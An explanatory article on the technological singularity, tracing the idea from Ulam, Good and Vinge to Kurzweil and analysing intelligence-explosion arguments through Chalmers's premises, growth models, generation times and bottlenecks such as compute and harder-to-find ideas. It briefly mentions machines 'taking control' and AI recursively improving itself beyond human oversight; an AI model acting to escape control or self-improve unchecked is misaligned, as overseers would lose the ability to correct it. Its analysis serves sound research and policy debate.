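# The Technological Singularity and the Technologies AI Is Compared With

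## What is the technological singularity, and where does the idea come from?

The technological singularity is a hypothetical point at which accelerating technology, usually through artificial intelligence (AI) more capable than any human, makes the future unlike the past and impossible to predict from it. The word comes from mathematics and physics. In mathematics, one divided by x has a singularity at zero because the result grows without limit as x shrinks towards zero. In physics, the usual example is the centre of a black hole, where the equations give an infinite density and stop producing usable answers. Writers on technology began to borrow the word in the 1950s and have used it for different ideas.

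### From von Neumann to Kurzweil

The earliest known use of "singularity" in this sense is a second-hand account in *John von Neumann* (Ulam, 1958), Stanislaw Ulam's long memoir of his friend. Von Neumann, a Hungarian-born mathematician and a founder of game theory and modern computing, had died in February 1957. Ulam recalled a conversation about the ever faster progress of technology, which seemed to be leading towards "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human life could not go on in its familiar form. He described the idea in one sentence, without giving a mechanism or date or mentioning intelligent machines. He did not make clear which of them came up with the word, though later writers credit von Neumann.

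The mechanism came from people thinking about computers. In 1951, Alan Turing suggested that thinking machines, once they existed, would soon outstrip human powers and at some stage take control, according to a timeline of early ideas in *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012). The timeline also shows that the British mathematician I. J. Good described a runaway process in 1959, six years before the paper that made it famous.

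Good (1965) began *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early. He also guessed that it would contain vast artificial neural circuitry, which now looks right. In the best-known passage, which Connolly, Althaus and Skipper quote at length in *Good Machine, Nice Machine, Superintelligent*, he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any person, however clever. Since designing machines is an intellectual activity, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind. The first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". In this passage, Good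 assumed without argument that better machines must lead to an explosion rather than to a run of ever smaller improvements.

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University who also wrote science fiction, applied the word "singularity" to this process. In a 2001 interview excerpted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* entry, Vinge recalled first using the term on a panel in 1982. He used it in print in the magazine *Omni* in January 1983, writing that humans would soon create intelligences greater than their own and that history would then reach a transition "as impenetrable as the knotted space-time at the center of a black hole". He also complained, as a writer, that a novel set more than a century ahead now needed a nuclear war in between to slow progress enough for the world to stay intelligible.

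Ten years later, Vinge made the full case at a NASA-sponsored symposium. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) named four routes to superhuman intelligence: computers that become intelligent in their own right, large networks that "wake up" together with their users, interfaces so close that the user counts as superhuman, and biological improvement of the brain. He argued that once such minds drive research, it will go much faster and produce still greater minds on a shorter timescale. He distinguished his view from that of von Neumann, who he thought had only normal technical progress in mind. For Vinge, superhuman intelligence was the essence of the singularity, and without it the world would get "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed".

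Vinge wrote that he would be surprised if the singularity came before 2005 or after 2030. He based this range largely on the trend in computer hardware. It is close to an estimate he cited from a 1992 workshop, where most participants thought computers were ten to forty years from matching the raw power of the brain, which meant between 2002 and 2032. A minority suspected that single neurons compute far more than people generally assumed, in which case the computers of the day might fall short of the brain by ten orders of magnitude. Vinge accepted that if the minority was right, the singularity might never come. The sign would be hardware curves that began to level off in the early 2000s because nobody could automate the design work needed to keep them rising.

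Vinge quotes Good's forecast that an ultraintelligent machine would more probably than not arrive within the twentieth century, but that forecast failed. As of October 2026, the period Vinge forecast has a little over four years left. Vinge died on 20 March 2024, as reported in Popular Science's *Vernor Vinge, influential sci-fi author who warned of AI ‘Singularity,’ has died*.

In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, the inventor Ray Kurzweil (2001) treats technology as a continuation of biological evolution and claims that both speed up because each stage supplies better tools for building the next. As a technology becomes more cost-effective, it also attracts more money, so the growth rate increases too. Any single method eventually reaches its limits, and another replaces it. His main evidence is a plot of 49 calculators and computers across the twentieth century, from mechanical calculators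 through relays, vacuum tubes and transistors to integrated circuits. Speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years from then to 1966, and every year by the time he was writing.

From this and similar series he concluded that the overall pace of technical change doubles about every decade. Ten years at twice the 2001 rate, ten at four times and five at eight times add up to 100 years of progress at the 2001 rate in 25 calendar years. Over the whole 21st century the total passes 20,000 years, the figure he gives. That figure is a little high because it credits each whole decade with a rate that progress reaches only at the decade's end; smooth doubling gives nearer 15,000. His assumption that "progress" is one quantity with one rate matters much more. People can measure speed per dollar, but they have to judge the pace of change since the first cells from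 a list of milestones that somebody chose, and recent milestones come to mind more easily than old ones.

*The Singularity Is Near* (Kurzweil, 2005), the book that made the idea popular, describes the singularity as a period rather than an instant, and as the culmination of a merger between human thought and human technology. Kurzweil has held to two dates, 2029 for a machine that passes the Turing test (holding a conversation that a judge cannot tell from a human's) and 2045 for the singularity. He said in a Science Friday radio interview about his 2024 book that the first would probably come early and that he was "sticking with" the second. He still gave 2045 in a talk the following year, according to MIT News' *Ray Kurzweil ’70 reinforces his optimism in tech progress* (2025). He tied that date to people having "fully merged with AI", at which point human intelligence would expand a millionfold.

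That condition matters in judging whether recent AI puts Kurzweil ahead of schedule or behind it. Progress in language models is directly relevant to his prediction for 2029 and to Vinge's window. It is much less relevant to 2045, because his prediction for 2045 also depends on technology that joins brains to machines.

### Three claims under one name

By this point the word covers at least three claims. The first is that technology accelerates, with each decade bringing more change than the one before. This is a claim about the historical record, and it could be true even in a world without intelligent machines. The second is that prediction fails beyond some horizon. Vinge argued that once the creative impetus stops coming from humans, its results become in some sense unknowable to them. The black-hole image fits this claim best, since Stephen Hawking wrote that at a singularity "our ability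 to predict the future would break down", a line the Long Now Foundation quotes when discussing Vinge. The third is Good's feedback loop, in which machines design better machines. This claim is about how research works and doesn't depend on a long historical trend, since the loop could start after a century of stagnation if somebody built the first such machine.

A person can hold one of these ideas without the others, and Kurzweil is the clearest example. He is a leading advocate of acceleration, but he rejects the horizon. He notes that some people think it impossible to look past the "event horizon" (the boundary around a black hole from behind which no light escapes), but he thinks humans can already make "meaningful statements about the nature of life after the Singularity". He predicts, for example, that most experience will move into virtual reality and that most of civilization's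 intelligence will be nonbiological. He also concedes that his curve has no singularity in the mathematical sense, since an exponential is finite on every date, and that the break in history exists only from the viewpoint of people who have not enhanced their brains. Kurzweil does describe a feedback loop in which scientists use their intelligence to become more intelligent, but these scientists are humans merged with machines, and he thinks they continue a trend that began with the first cells. Somebody could therefore accept all his charts and still think Good was wrong about machines.

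The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky pointed out in 2007 that the versions conflict. Kurzweil extends his curves past the arrival of superhuman intelligence, but Vinge thinks extrapolation has to stop there.

Evidence for one claim therefore does not automatically support the next. Falling chip prices support the claim of acceleration but provide little evidence about whether a machine can do original research. If a machine did do original research, that would support the feedback loop, but we still wouldn't know how much of what followed humans could foresee.

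After co-editing a volume in which proponents and critics answered one another, the computer scientist Amnon Eden concluded in *The Singularity Controversy* (2016) that all serious accounts of the singularity combine acceleration, discontinuity and superintelligence. Acceleration means growth in some quantity, which may be computing power per dollar, economic output or intelligence. Discontinuity means a turning point in human history, and Eden thinks the metaphor behind it is the black hole rather than mathematical infinity. Superintelligence means minds so far beyond ours that measures such as IQ lose their meaning.

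As a summary of how people use the word this works fairly well, though Kurzweil fits only if an apparent discontinuity counts as one. It also makes it easy to say what a critic is objecting to. The physicist Eric Chaisson, whom Eden treats as a powerful opponent, accepts two of the three parts. Chaisson tracks the energy that flows through each gram of a system per second, and finds it rising from galaxies through living things to aeroplanes. He expects superintelligence to come next in the series. What he denies is the discontinuity: on a cosmic scale, he sees no reason to rank this step above earlier ones. (That may be true of the cosmos and still be little comfort to the species that gets overtaken.)

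Eden also distinguishes between a singularity of machines, in which artificial systems become superintelligent but people do not, and a singularity of enhanced humans. In the second kind, people become superintelligent by merging with their technology or amplifying their own minds, and gene-based enhancement is one proposed method. Writers tend to describe the machine version as a danger and the human version as an escape from disease and ageing. Eden blames much of the confusion in public debate on people mixing up the two. Kurzweil's singularity is clearly the human kind. Vinge allowed for both, and in 1993 he thought amplifying humans was probably easier, since in humans "the hardest development problems have already been solved". Most of the current debate is about machines.

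### Superintelligence, self-improvement and takeoff

Superintelligence, in its usual sense, is AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly all intellectual work, so a chess program does not qualify, however well it plays. Vinge distinguished "weak" superhumanity, a human-equivalent mind running much faster, from "strong" superhumanity, a better mind. He doubted that speed alone could produce the strong kind, since a dog's mind run at very high speed for a thousand years might never arrive at a human insight.

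Recursive self-improvement is AI doing the research that produces its own successors. When each generation speeds up the next, the result is Good's intelligence explosion. The term covers very different systems, which vary in how much of the work people still do. The mathematician Sergiu Klainerman describes three of them in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026). AlphaZero taught itself chess and Go by playing against itself, but within a learning framework that humans designed and that never changed. The Darwin Gödel Machine repeatedly modifies its own coding software and tests the changes on programming benchmarks, so one modification can make it better at finding the next. AlphaEvolve proposes and evaluates changes to algorithms, including some used to train the language model it runs on. Klainerman grants that such systems improve parts of the machinery they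 learn with, but he denies that they come close to a self-sustaining acceleration of general intelligence, which seems right for these three systems.

Takeoff is the passage from roughly human-level AI to far superhuman AI. A fast takeoff lasts days to months, and a slow one lasts years to decades. The difference matters in practice because a government or company that notices a problem during a slow takeoff has time to respond. Authors have considered the whole range of speeds. Eden mentions "hard takeoff" scenarios lasting a few hours, alongside accounts of change over decades, and Vinge wondered what the world would look like "a month or two (or a day or two)" after the event.

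Public figures use "takeoff" more loosely. Klainerman quotes Sam Altman, chief executive of the AI company OpenAI, as saying in June 2025 that "the takeoff has started". Sixteen months have passed, so if Altman was right, the takeoff is not fast by the definition above.

### Why people reach for comparisons

Nobody has yet observed a complete takeoff, so there are no earlier cases from which to estimate how long one lasts, how often one stalls, or what happens to the species that started it. People argue instead by analogy with processes they already know. When Vinge considered what happens in the weeks after the singularity, he wrote, "I have only analogies to point to", and pointed to the rise of humankind. Natural selection solves problems by testing solutions in the world, one generation at a time, whereas humans can run the tests in their heads thousands of times faster. Vinge thought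 that machines that ran such tests even faster would leave humans about as far behind as humans had left the other animals.

Klainerman also draws a comparison, but reaches the opposite conclusion. For seventy years biologists have tried to make self-replicating life out of ordinary chemistry. They have produced many of the components but have not made them sustain one another, even though living cells prove that such a system can exist. A machine that keeps improving itself without human help has no known counterpart in nature, so Klainerman expects it to be harder still to build.

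Both comparisons have a factual basis, but they cannot both be a good guide to AI. Choosing between them requires finding out what determines the speed of progress in each case, and whether the same thing determines it in AI research. In Klainerman's case, the difficulty is that reactions that work in isolation can fail when other compounds are in the flask. Anyone who uses this as evidence about AI has to show that software components interfere with each other to a similar degree.

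## How does the argument for an intelligence explosion work?

In numbered steps, Good's argument of 1965 runs:

1. An ultraintelligent machine surpasses every human at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So such a machine could design better machines than humans can.
4. Those machines could design better machines again, and so on.
5. So an intelligence explosion would follow.

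Step 1 is a definition, step 2 is hard to deny, and step 3 follows from them. Good never stated step 4, but the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) that it is implicit in the argument. Without step 4, one machine builds one better machine and the process stops.

Step 5 does not follow even if step 4 is true. Suppose the first machine designs one that is 10% better, which designs one that is 5% better, then 2.5%, with the gain halving each time. Every machine designs a better one, as Good said, yet none is more than 22% better than the first. Good also left out how long each round takes. If designing each successor took fifty years, progress would be too slow to count as an explosion. So the argument must also establish how large each gain is and how long it takes.

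Good also assumes more than the argument needs. The loop requires a machine that is good at AI research, even if it is poor at everything else. This makes it harder to tell when the loop has begun. According to *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, some observers see today's AI-assisted research as the early stages of Good's loop, while others see new tools for human researchers, comparable to spreadsheets replacing paper. Loops involving tools are old. As Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) note in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, better chips run better software for designing chips. They think AI may differ in how much of the work it takes over. As machines do more of the research, each improvement in software speeds up a larger part of the process that produces the next one.

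### Chalmers's premises and defeaters

The philosopher David Chalmers rebuilt the argument in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010), so that anyone who rejects the conclusion has to say where it goes wrong. He uses "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average human and "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++" is as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. His argument runs:

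1. There will be AI before long, absent defeaters.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after, absent defeaters.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after, absent defeaters.
4. So there will be AI++ before too long, absent defeaters.

Chalmers takes "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades, which is slow compared with what most writers on the subject have in mind. A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems, human or artificial, from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems. Examples include a nuclear war, an effective ban on building such machines, and a general loss of interest in building them.

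He argues for the step from AI to AI+ on the grounds that people will probably build AI by a method they can extend. With programming and machine learning, engineers who get a system working can usually go on to make a better one. Ordinary reproduction can't be extended this way, since parents produce a human-level intelligence but can't change the process to produce a greater one.

The argument depends most on the step from AI+ to AI++. Chalmers supports this step with the proportionality thesis that an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If a machine 10% better than its designer can design another that is 10% better again, the gains compound, and about 48 generations give a hundredfold increase. Good's version lacked this thesis, which rules out the series of shrinking improvements described above. The thesis is also the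 part of the argument most open to criticism, because research in many fields gets harder as it goes on.

Someone who expects each improvement to be harder to find than the last is denying Chalmers's premise 3. The qualification "absent defeaters" doesn't answer this objection, because the machines would be using their full capacity and still falling short. A lasting government ban on AI research, by contrast, would be a defeater, so someone who expects one can still accept all of Chalmers's premises.

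The proportionality thesis is also difficult to assess because there is no agreed scale for intelligence, so it is unclear what "10% better" means. Ord gives the example of chess programs, whose Elo ratings have risen roughly in a straight line. But Elo is a logarithmic scale, and if playing strength is measured by the odds of beating a fixed opponent, the same programs have improved exponentially. Whether returns look constant, rising or shrinking can therefore depend on which of two reasonable scales is used.

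### A simple model of growth

Economists avoid part of this problem by measuring something they can count, usually how much AI work a given amount of computing power yields. Call this the level of software, A. A simple equation for its growth rate, g, is

g = k × S^λ × A^(−β)

Here S is research effort, such as the number of researchers, and k is a constant. The exponent λ (lambda) sets how much progress increases with effort, and it falls below 1 if researchers duplicate one another's work. The exponent β (beta) sets how fast ideas get harder to find as software improves. Ord says economists call the duplication "stepping on toes" and the growing difficulty of finding ideas "fishing out". The equation's form comes from Charles Jones's 1995 model of economic growth.

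If a fixed number of humans do the research, g falls as A rises, so progress slows. Steady progress then requires a growing number of researchers. Chan and colleagues note that economists have found this pattern in computer hardware, agriculture and drug development.

Now suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. Software that is twice as efficient runs twice as many AI researchers on those chips, so S rises in proportion to A. Replacing S with A makes the growth rate proportional to A^(λ−β). If λ is larger than β, the growth rate rises whenever software improves.

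This is usually expressed as the returns to research, r = λ/β, which is the number of times software doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. The threshold is 1 because, when AI is the workforce, a doubling of software also doubles the effort. Progress accelerates if that doubled effort produces more than one further doubling of software, and slows if it produces less. At exactly 1, software keeps doubling at regular intervals, which is all that Chalmers's proportionality thesis implies if every generation takes equally long.

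Suppose, using invented numbers, that λ is 1 and the first doubling takes 12 months. If β is 0.5, r is 2 and each doubling takes about 0.71 times as long as the one before, so the second takes about 8.5 months. If β is 2, r is 0.5 and each doubling takes twice as long as the one before, so the second takes 24 months.

| Doublings of software | Time elapsed if r = 2 | Time elapsed if r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
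| 1 | 12 months | 1 year |
| 2 | 20 months | 3 years |
| 3 | 26 months | 7 years |
| 5 | 34 months | 31 years |
| 10 | 40 months | 1,023 years |
| Without limit | 41 months | Never |

With r at 2, the times shrink fast enough that their sum is finite, so software passes every finite level by about month 41, which is a singularity in the mathematical sense. With r at 0.5, the machines keep improving themselves forever, but nobody would call it an explosion. Both columns start with the same machine doing all its own research at the same initial speed, and they differ only in how quickly ideas get harder to find.

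The model treats λ and β as constant at every level of software, although people can only measure them over the range that research has already covered. It also ignores the computing power that experiments use. Ord points out that because A measures efficiency, a runaway rise in A is really a "labour explosion", with ever more AI workers of the same quality. He thinks this makes the model something of a lower bound, because the workers could also research how to make themselves more intelligent.

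### Solomonoff's model and generation time

The equation also treats improvement as continuous, as if AI got slightly better every second and used each gain immediately. Real AI systems come in versions, and each one takes time to build.

Ord describes a model, published in 1985 by Ray Solomonoff, an American pioneer of AI, that specifies how long each round of improvement takes. Suppose AI can do the work needed to keep doubling computer speeds, and the first doubling takes two years. The digital researchers then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that takes six months, and so on. The infinite series of doublings fits into four years. In the growth model's terms, Solomonoff set λ to 1 and β to 0, so ideas never got harder to find. In real chipmaking, each further doubling has required more researchers and more money, and new chips depend on factories that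 take years to build.

Ord's own theorem is about loops that run in separate rounds. Each round produces a new version, and he calls the time this takes the "generation time." He proves that capability becomes infinite at a finite date if and only if, over infinitely many rounds, the generation times add up to a finite total and the gains in capability add up to an infinite one.

Each round adds a finite amount, so reaching infinity by a given date requires infinitely many rounds before then. The generation times must therefore add up to a finite total. Times of 1 year, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on meet this condition because they add up to two years. Times of 1 year, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on also shrink towards zero, but too slowly, so their total grows without limit.

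Large gains cannot make up for slow rounds. If the nth round takes 1/n of a year, there is no singularity, even when each gain is far larger than all earlier gains combined. But if the nth round takes slightly less time, 1/n^1.01 of a year, a gain of just 1/n per round is enough to produce one. If every round must take at least some fixed amount of time, a singularity is impossible whatever the gains.

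The theorem shows that the r = 2 column in the table stops being believable after the fifth doubling, which takes three months and ends at month 34. Every later doubling has to take less than three months, but Chan and colleagues report that training a leading model can currently take three months or more. If each generation needed a new training run of that length, each run would have to deliver more and more doublings at once, and the singularity at month 41 would disappear. Developers can get around this by improving a trained model repeatedly without starting again, or by making training more efficient so that it takes less time, but nobody knows how much time these methods can save.

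Ord thinks it is highly unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. Some loops are very short. For example, an AI agent can rewrite the software around it in seconds. But that software is a small part of what makes a system good at research, so he expects such a loop to run out of improvements quickly if nothing else changes.

He sketches a more plausible course, in which progress begins at the speed of human research. As AI takes over the work, generation times fall and the growth rate climbs. When generation times reach their minimum, the growth rate stops rising and progress continues as a steady but much faster exponential. Much later, it levels off as it approaches some limit on intelligence or efficiency.

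If a good measure of AI grew by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, it would be growing faster than exponentially. The simple equation would imply that the measure was heading for infinity, but if the same pattern continued, it would still be finite on any given date. Ord concludes that nobody can confirm or rule out an explosion from a limited stretch of data without strong assumptions about what comes later. He suggests that governments could require AI companies to report their generation times, which seems an easy way to learn something useful.

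### Why infinity is impossible and a burst still matters

Hardly anyone in this debate expects anything infinite to happen, and Ord is not sure that anyone working in the field does. Chan and colleagues point out that hardware can only run so fast and that some problems have to be solved in sequence, which adding researchers can't speed up. They also hold that r must eventually drop below 1 as software approaches computational and physical limits. In a 2003 exchange with Vinge and the roboticist Hans Moravec, which Ord cites, even Kurzweil thought it hard to explain how a finite world could produce infinite knowledge.

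One harmless exception is a measure such as the average time between failures, which Ord notes becomes infinite when a system stops making mistakes on some kind of task. Being 100% reliable on those tasks is possible and implies little about intelligence in general.

A model can fail at the end and still be right about the part that matters. Bacteria in a dish multiply exponentially only until they run short of food, but anyone who ignored the exponential for that reason would be badly wrong about the first day. In the r = 2 illustration, software is 32 times better after 34 months and about a thousand times better after 40. If a limit ended the process there, the improvement would never become infinite, but people would still have to deal with a thousandfold improvement, most of it in the last six months.

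Research would not have to keep accelerating to cause a problem. Ord considers AI that makes research ten times faster and then stays at that speed. Each year would then bring a decade of progress at the human rate, but many of the things that keep technology safe would speed up much less. Chan and colleagues use the example of AI that helps people design both viruses and vaccines. A virus spreads by itself, but people have to manufacture a vaccine, distribute it and give it to one person at a time.

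### Efficiency returns and capability returns

The growth model treats having more AI researchers as equivalent to having better ones. The economist Karthik Tadepalli, of the research institute GovAI, objects to this in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026). He points out that, under the model, enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli reasonably finds this implausible.

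He therefore splits AI progress into two parts. Capability is the share of AI research tasks that AI can do. Efficiency is AI's research output per unit of computing power on those tasks. Doing the same task better counts as efficiency here, which isn't how most people use the word. He holds the number of human researchers and the stock of chips fixed, and asks under what conditions progress would still keep accelerating.

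Each part has its own version of r. Efficiency returns are the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research. Capability returns are the number of times the research ceiling doubles for each doubling of cumulative research. The ceiling is the most research that could get done with unlimited computing power, given the tasks that only humans can do. Tadepalli proves that, in his model, a self-sustaining acceleration needs each return to be above 1, however high the other is.

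If efficiency improves fast enough but capability does not, AI finishes its own tasks almost instantly and then has to wait for humans to finish theirs. Economists call this the Baumol effect, in which the tasks that remain slow limit the overall pace. If only capability improves fast enough, AI can do nearly everything, but the fixed stock of chips has to be spread over more and more tasks. The number of automated researchers does not grow, and ideas keep getting harder to find.

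How much the remaining human tasks limit the speed of research depends on how far other work can substitute for them. Suppose humans still have to do 10% of the tasks. If no amount of other work can make up for a missing task, research can go at most ten times as fast as it would with humans alone. With the degree of substitution that Tadepalli uses as his baseline, his formula puts the limit at roughly 370 times. I would not want a conclusion to depend on such a large difference if capability were the main constraint, but in his results capability usually isn't the main constraint.

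To estimate capability returns, Tadepalli needs to know how fast the human-only share is shrinking, but there is no public list of AI research tasks. He instead uses the time horizon measured by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that it completes with a 50% success rate. He assumes that AI can do every task shorter than its horizon and none that are longer. From the spread of task lengths in METR's test suite, he calculates that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the remaining human work, though the low end of the range he considers is 30%. This step is probably the weakest part of the estimate, because METR assembled the suite's 96 tasks to test models, and they may not resemble a typical month's work at an AI company.

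Tadepalli's central estimates are 3.45 for capability returns and 1.07 for efficiency returns. Both are above 1, but their 95% intervals (0.60 to 8.22 and 0.45 to 2.52) include values below 1. When he drew the uncertain inputs at random 200,000 times, both conditions held in 49% of the draws. He warns that this is not the probability of an explosion, since it depends on the ranges he chose for the inputs. He is more confident that efficiency returns are the lower of the two, as they were in 80% of the draws. If he is right, news that AI can do a wider range of research tasks is weaker evidence of an explosion than it seems, and the figure to watch is how fast the computation needed for a given task is falling.

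His model leaves out the need for computing power in training and experiments, which could stop an explosion even if both conditions held. It also leaves out feedback loops through the rest of the economy, which Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) model in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* In their model, advances in one field of research raise productivity in others, and higher economic output pays for more research. Both effects help offset the growing difficulty of finding ideas, so hardware and investment might help sustain a slower explosion even if software alone could not sustain one.

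### The September 2026 paper

The paper by Chan and colleagues, released on 28 September 2026, brought the argument to a much wider audience. It has more than 20 authors, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the founders of modern AI, as well as OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark. They wrote in a personal capacity, according to *The window for action may close* (Stan, 2026), and a programme at the University of Cambridge published the paper.

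They define an intelligence explosion as an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of progress into months or less. This claim is weaker than Good's and doesn't require anything to become infinite. They concentrate on software because a developer can put a better AI system to work on research almost immediately, whereas better hardware takes longer because it depends on factories. The mechanism is the loop in the growth model, in which AI enlarges the research workforce and the larger workforce produces better AI.

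To show how large that workforce could be, they estimate that OpenAI has enough computing power to generate about 10 trillion tokens (fragments of text) a day. On one set of AI research tasks, models used about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours. That works out to 20 million researcher-days of work a day, and they allow for a factor of ten either way. This figure depends on expert-level AI costing no more to run than today's systems, and on OpenAI taking all that capacity away from its customers. Even 1% of that capacity would still do far more work than the thousands of researchers that the leading companies employ.

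The paper calculates that progress would become ten times faster within about 1.5 years of full automation, so that a year's progress at today's pace would take about five weeks. It averages historical estimates from three areas of AI research to get λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. With these values, each doubling takes about 76% as long as the one before, starting from 4.5 months. A λ above 1 is odd because it means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the rate of progress, which Jones's model rules out. But the result does not depend heavily on it. With λ lowered to 1 and r kept the same, the tenfold acceleration takes about 23 months instead of 17. The result depends much more on r staying that high for eight or more doublings and on no other bottleneck slowing progress, and the paper states both conditions.

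Their firmest claim is that AI is on track to do most AI research within a few years, and possibly all of it. They are more careful about the explosion itself. They call the evidence preliminary and sometimes mixed, and conclude that "a coherent pathway" to an explosion is consistent with what is known. They say productivity gains have not yet reached the necessary threshold, though newer systems are likely approaching it. Some coverage was less careful. In *"Window for action may close" if AI begins improving itself* (Olson, 2026), Axios reported them as saying that self-improving models "will create" an explosion, although the article later says, correctly, that they consider it far from certain.

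Their policy advice is firmer than their forecast. They want governments to find out how far companies have automated their research, develop ways of slowing or constraining it, and prepare society for the effects. They argue that laws and safeguards can take years to put in place, so governments that wait for proof of an explosion would start too late. This argument supports measures that have few downsides or are useful anyway, such as requiring companies to report on their automated research. Justifying restrictions that delay medical research or other benefits requires a better estimate of how likely an explosion is. They acknowledge that policymakers have to weigh those delayed or lost benefits.

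## What could stop the feedback loop?

The loop in the growth model keeps accelerating only if software improves faster than ideas get harder to find and research doesn't run short of something that better software can't supply. Critics dispute both conditions. Some also doubt that "intelligence" is a single thing that a machine could keep increasing.

### Ideas get harder to find

The best-known evidence that research slows down comes from the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb, who published *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* in 2020. They compare the growth rate of something countable, such as the number of transistors on a chip, with the amount of research behind that growth. If the growth rate stays flat while the number of researchers climbs, each researcher must be achieving less.

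Computer chips are a prime example. Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, held for decades. But by 2014, sustaining that pace took 18 times as much research as in 1971, according to *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth* from EIG, an American think tank. Research effort therefore had to double about every ten years. The four economists report the same pattern "everywhere we look".

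In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad points out that developed countries increased their spending on agricultural research by more than 60% between 1971 and 1991, yet growth in crop yields per acre fell by 15%. Each dollar bought a little over half as much growth as before. (The productivity of drug research has fallen much further.) Thorstad doesn't expect AI researchers to escape this. He compares research to fishing in a pond where the easy fish are caught first, so even a better angler is left with the harder ones. He allows one partial exception. Human scientists slow down partly because they have more and more to learn before they reach the edge of their field, and machines handle large amounts of knowledge well.

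The chip figures are less damaging to the argument for an explosion than they look. Over those 43 years, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times while research effort doubled about four times. That is about five doublings of transistor count for each doubling of research effort, which puts r for chips at roughly 5. If chips could have done all the work of designing and making their successors, these figures would have implied acceleration, despite the eighteenfold fall in research productivity. The argument looks weaker for farming, where r is probably below 1, because research spending grew by about 2.4% a year and crop yields rarely grow that fast for long.

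Both sides can therefore agree that ideas get harder to find but still disagree about an explosion, because they differ on whether r for AI software is above 1.

Estimates of r are too close to 1 for anyone to be confident whether the true value is above or below it. Erdil and colleagues found in 2024 that r could be above 1, but *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) describes that evidence as imperfect and mixed. Chan and colleagues used averages that imply about 1.4. Tadepalli put efficiency returns at 1.07, and he attributes 45% of his uncertainty about an explosion to the rate of efficiency progress.

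The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas are more doubtful. In *Are we approaching an intelligence explosion?*, published in November 2026, they show that AI progress has accelerated but that each unit of it has cost more research money than the one before. They also estimate a model of recursive self-improvement and conclude that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find, which makes an explosion less likely. This is how Smith (2026) summarises their work in *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*

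Their spending figures suggest that bigger budgets could account for some of the recent acceleration. But a rising price per unit of progress does not show that r is below 1, since transistors also became more expensive to improve and their r was about 5. The result also depends on what counts as a unit. Nobody has found a natural scale for AI capability, and a one-point gain on an index may represent a much larger improvement near the top than near the bottom.

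### Computing power as a bottleneck

An AI researcher needs chips as well as ideas, because most ideas about training have to be tested in experiments. If only software improves, the number of AI researchers can multiply while the stock of chips stays the same. Whether this stops the loop depends on how well extra thinking can make up for a shortage of experiments.

Economists call two inputs substitutes if more of one can largely replace the other, and complements if each is of little use without the other. They measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma). A value above 1 means substitutes, and a value below 1 means complements. A common formula for research effort, F, with equal weight on chips (K) and researchers (L), is

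F = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

At σ = 1, the formula becomes the square root of K times L. Suppose chips, researchers and research effort all start at 1, and only the number of researchers increases.

| Elasticity of substitution (σ) | Research effort with 10 times the researchers | With 1,000 times | With no limit on researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (perfect complements) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
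| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | No limit |
| 2 | 4.3 | 266 | No limit |

With the same chips, a thousand times as many researchers achieve only about twice as much at σ = 0.5, but 266 times as much at σ = 2. The larger gain might come from choosing experiments more carefully or learning more from small ones.

Whitfill and Wu work out what unlimited growth requires in each case. If σ is above 1, the chips don't matter in the long run and the usual condition applies, that r must exceed 1. If σ is exactly 1, the condition is stricter. With the equal weights used here, r would have to exceed 2, so the 1.4 that Chan and colleagues use would be too low. If σ is below 1, an explosion requires ideas to get *easier* to find as software improves. Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible, since a fixed number of human researchers could then set off an explosion without help from AI.

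These conditions are for growth that never stops accelerating, so a large burst is possible even if they aren't met. At σ = 0.9, chips and researchers are complements, and the formula caps research effort at 512 times its starting level. A thousand times as many researchers would still get about 17 times as much done.

To estimate σ, Whitfill and Wu looked at how AI companies divide their spending between computing power and staff. A company that wants the most research for its money buys more of whichever input becomes cheaper, and it shifts further if one input easily replaces the other. In their baseline model, when wages rise by 1% relative to the price of computing, the ratio of computing power to staff rises by σ%. They collected 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, from DeepMind (starting in 2014), OpenAI (2016), Anthropic (2022) and DeepSeek (2023), all up to 2024.

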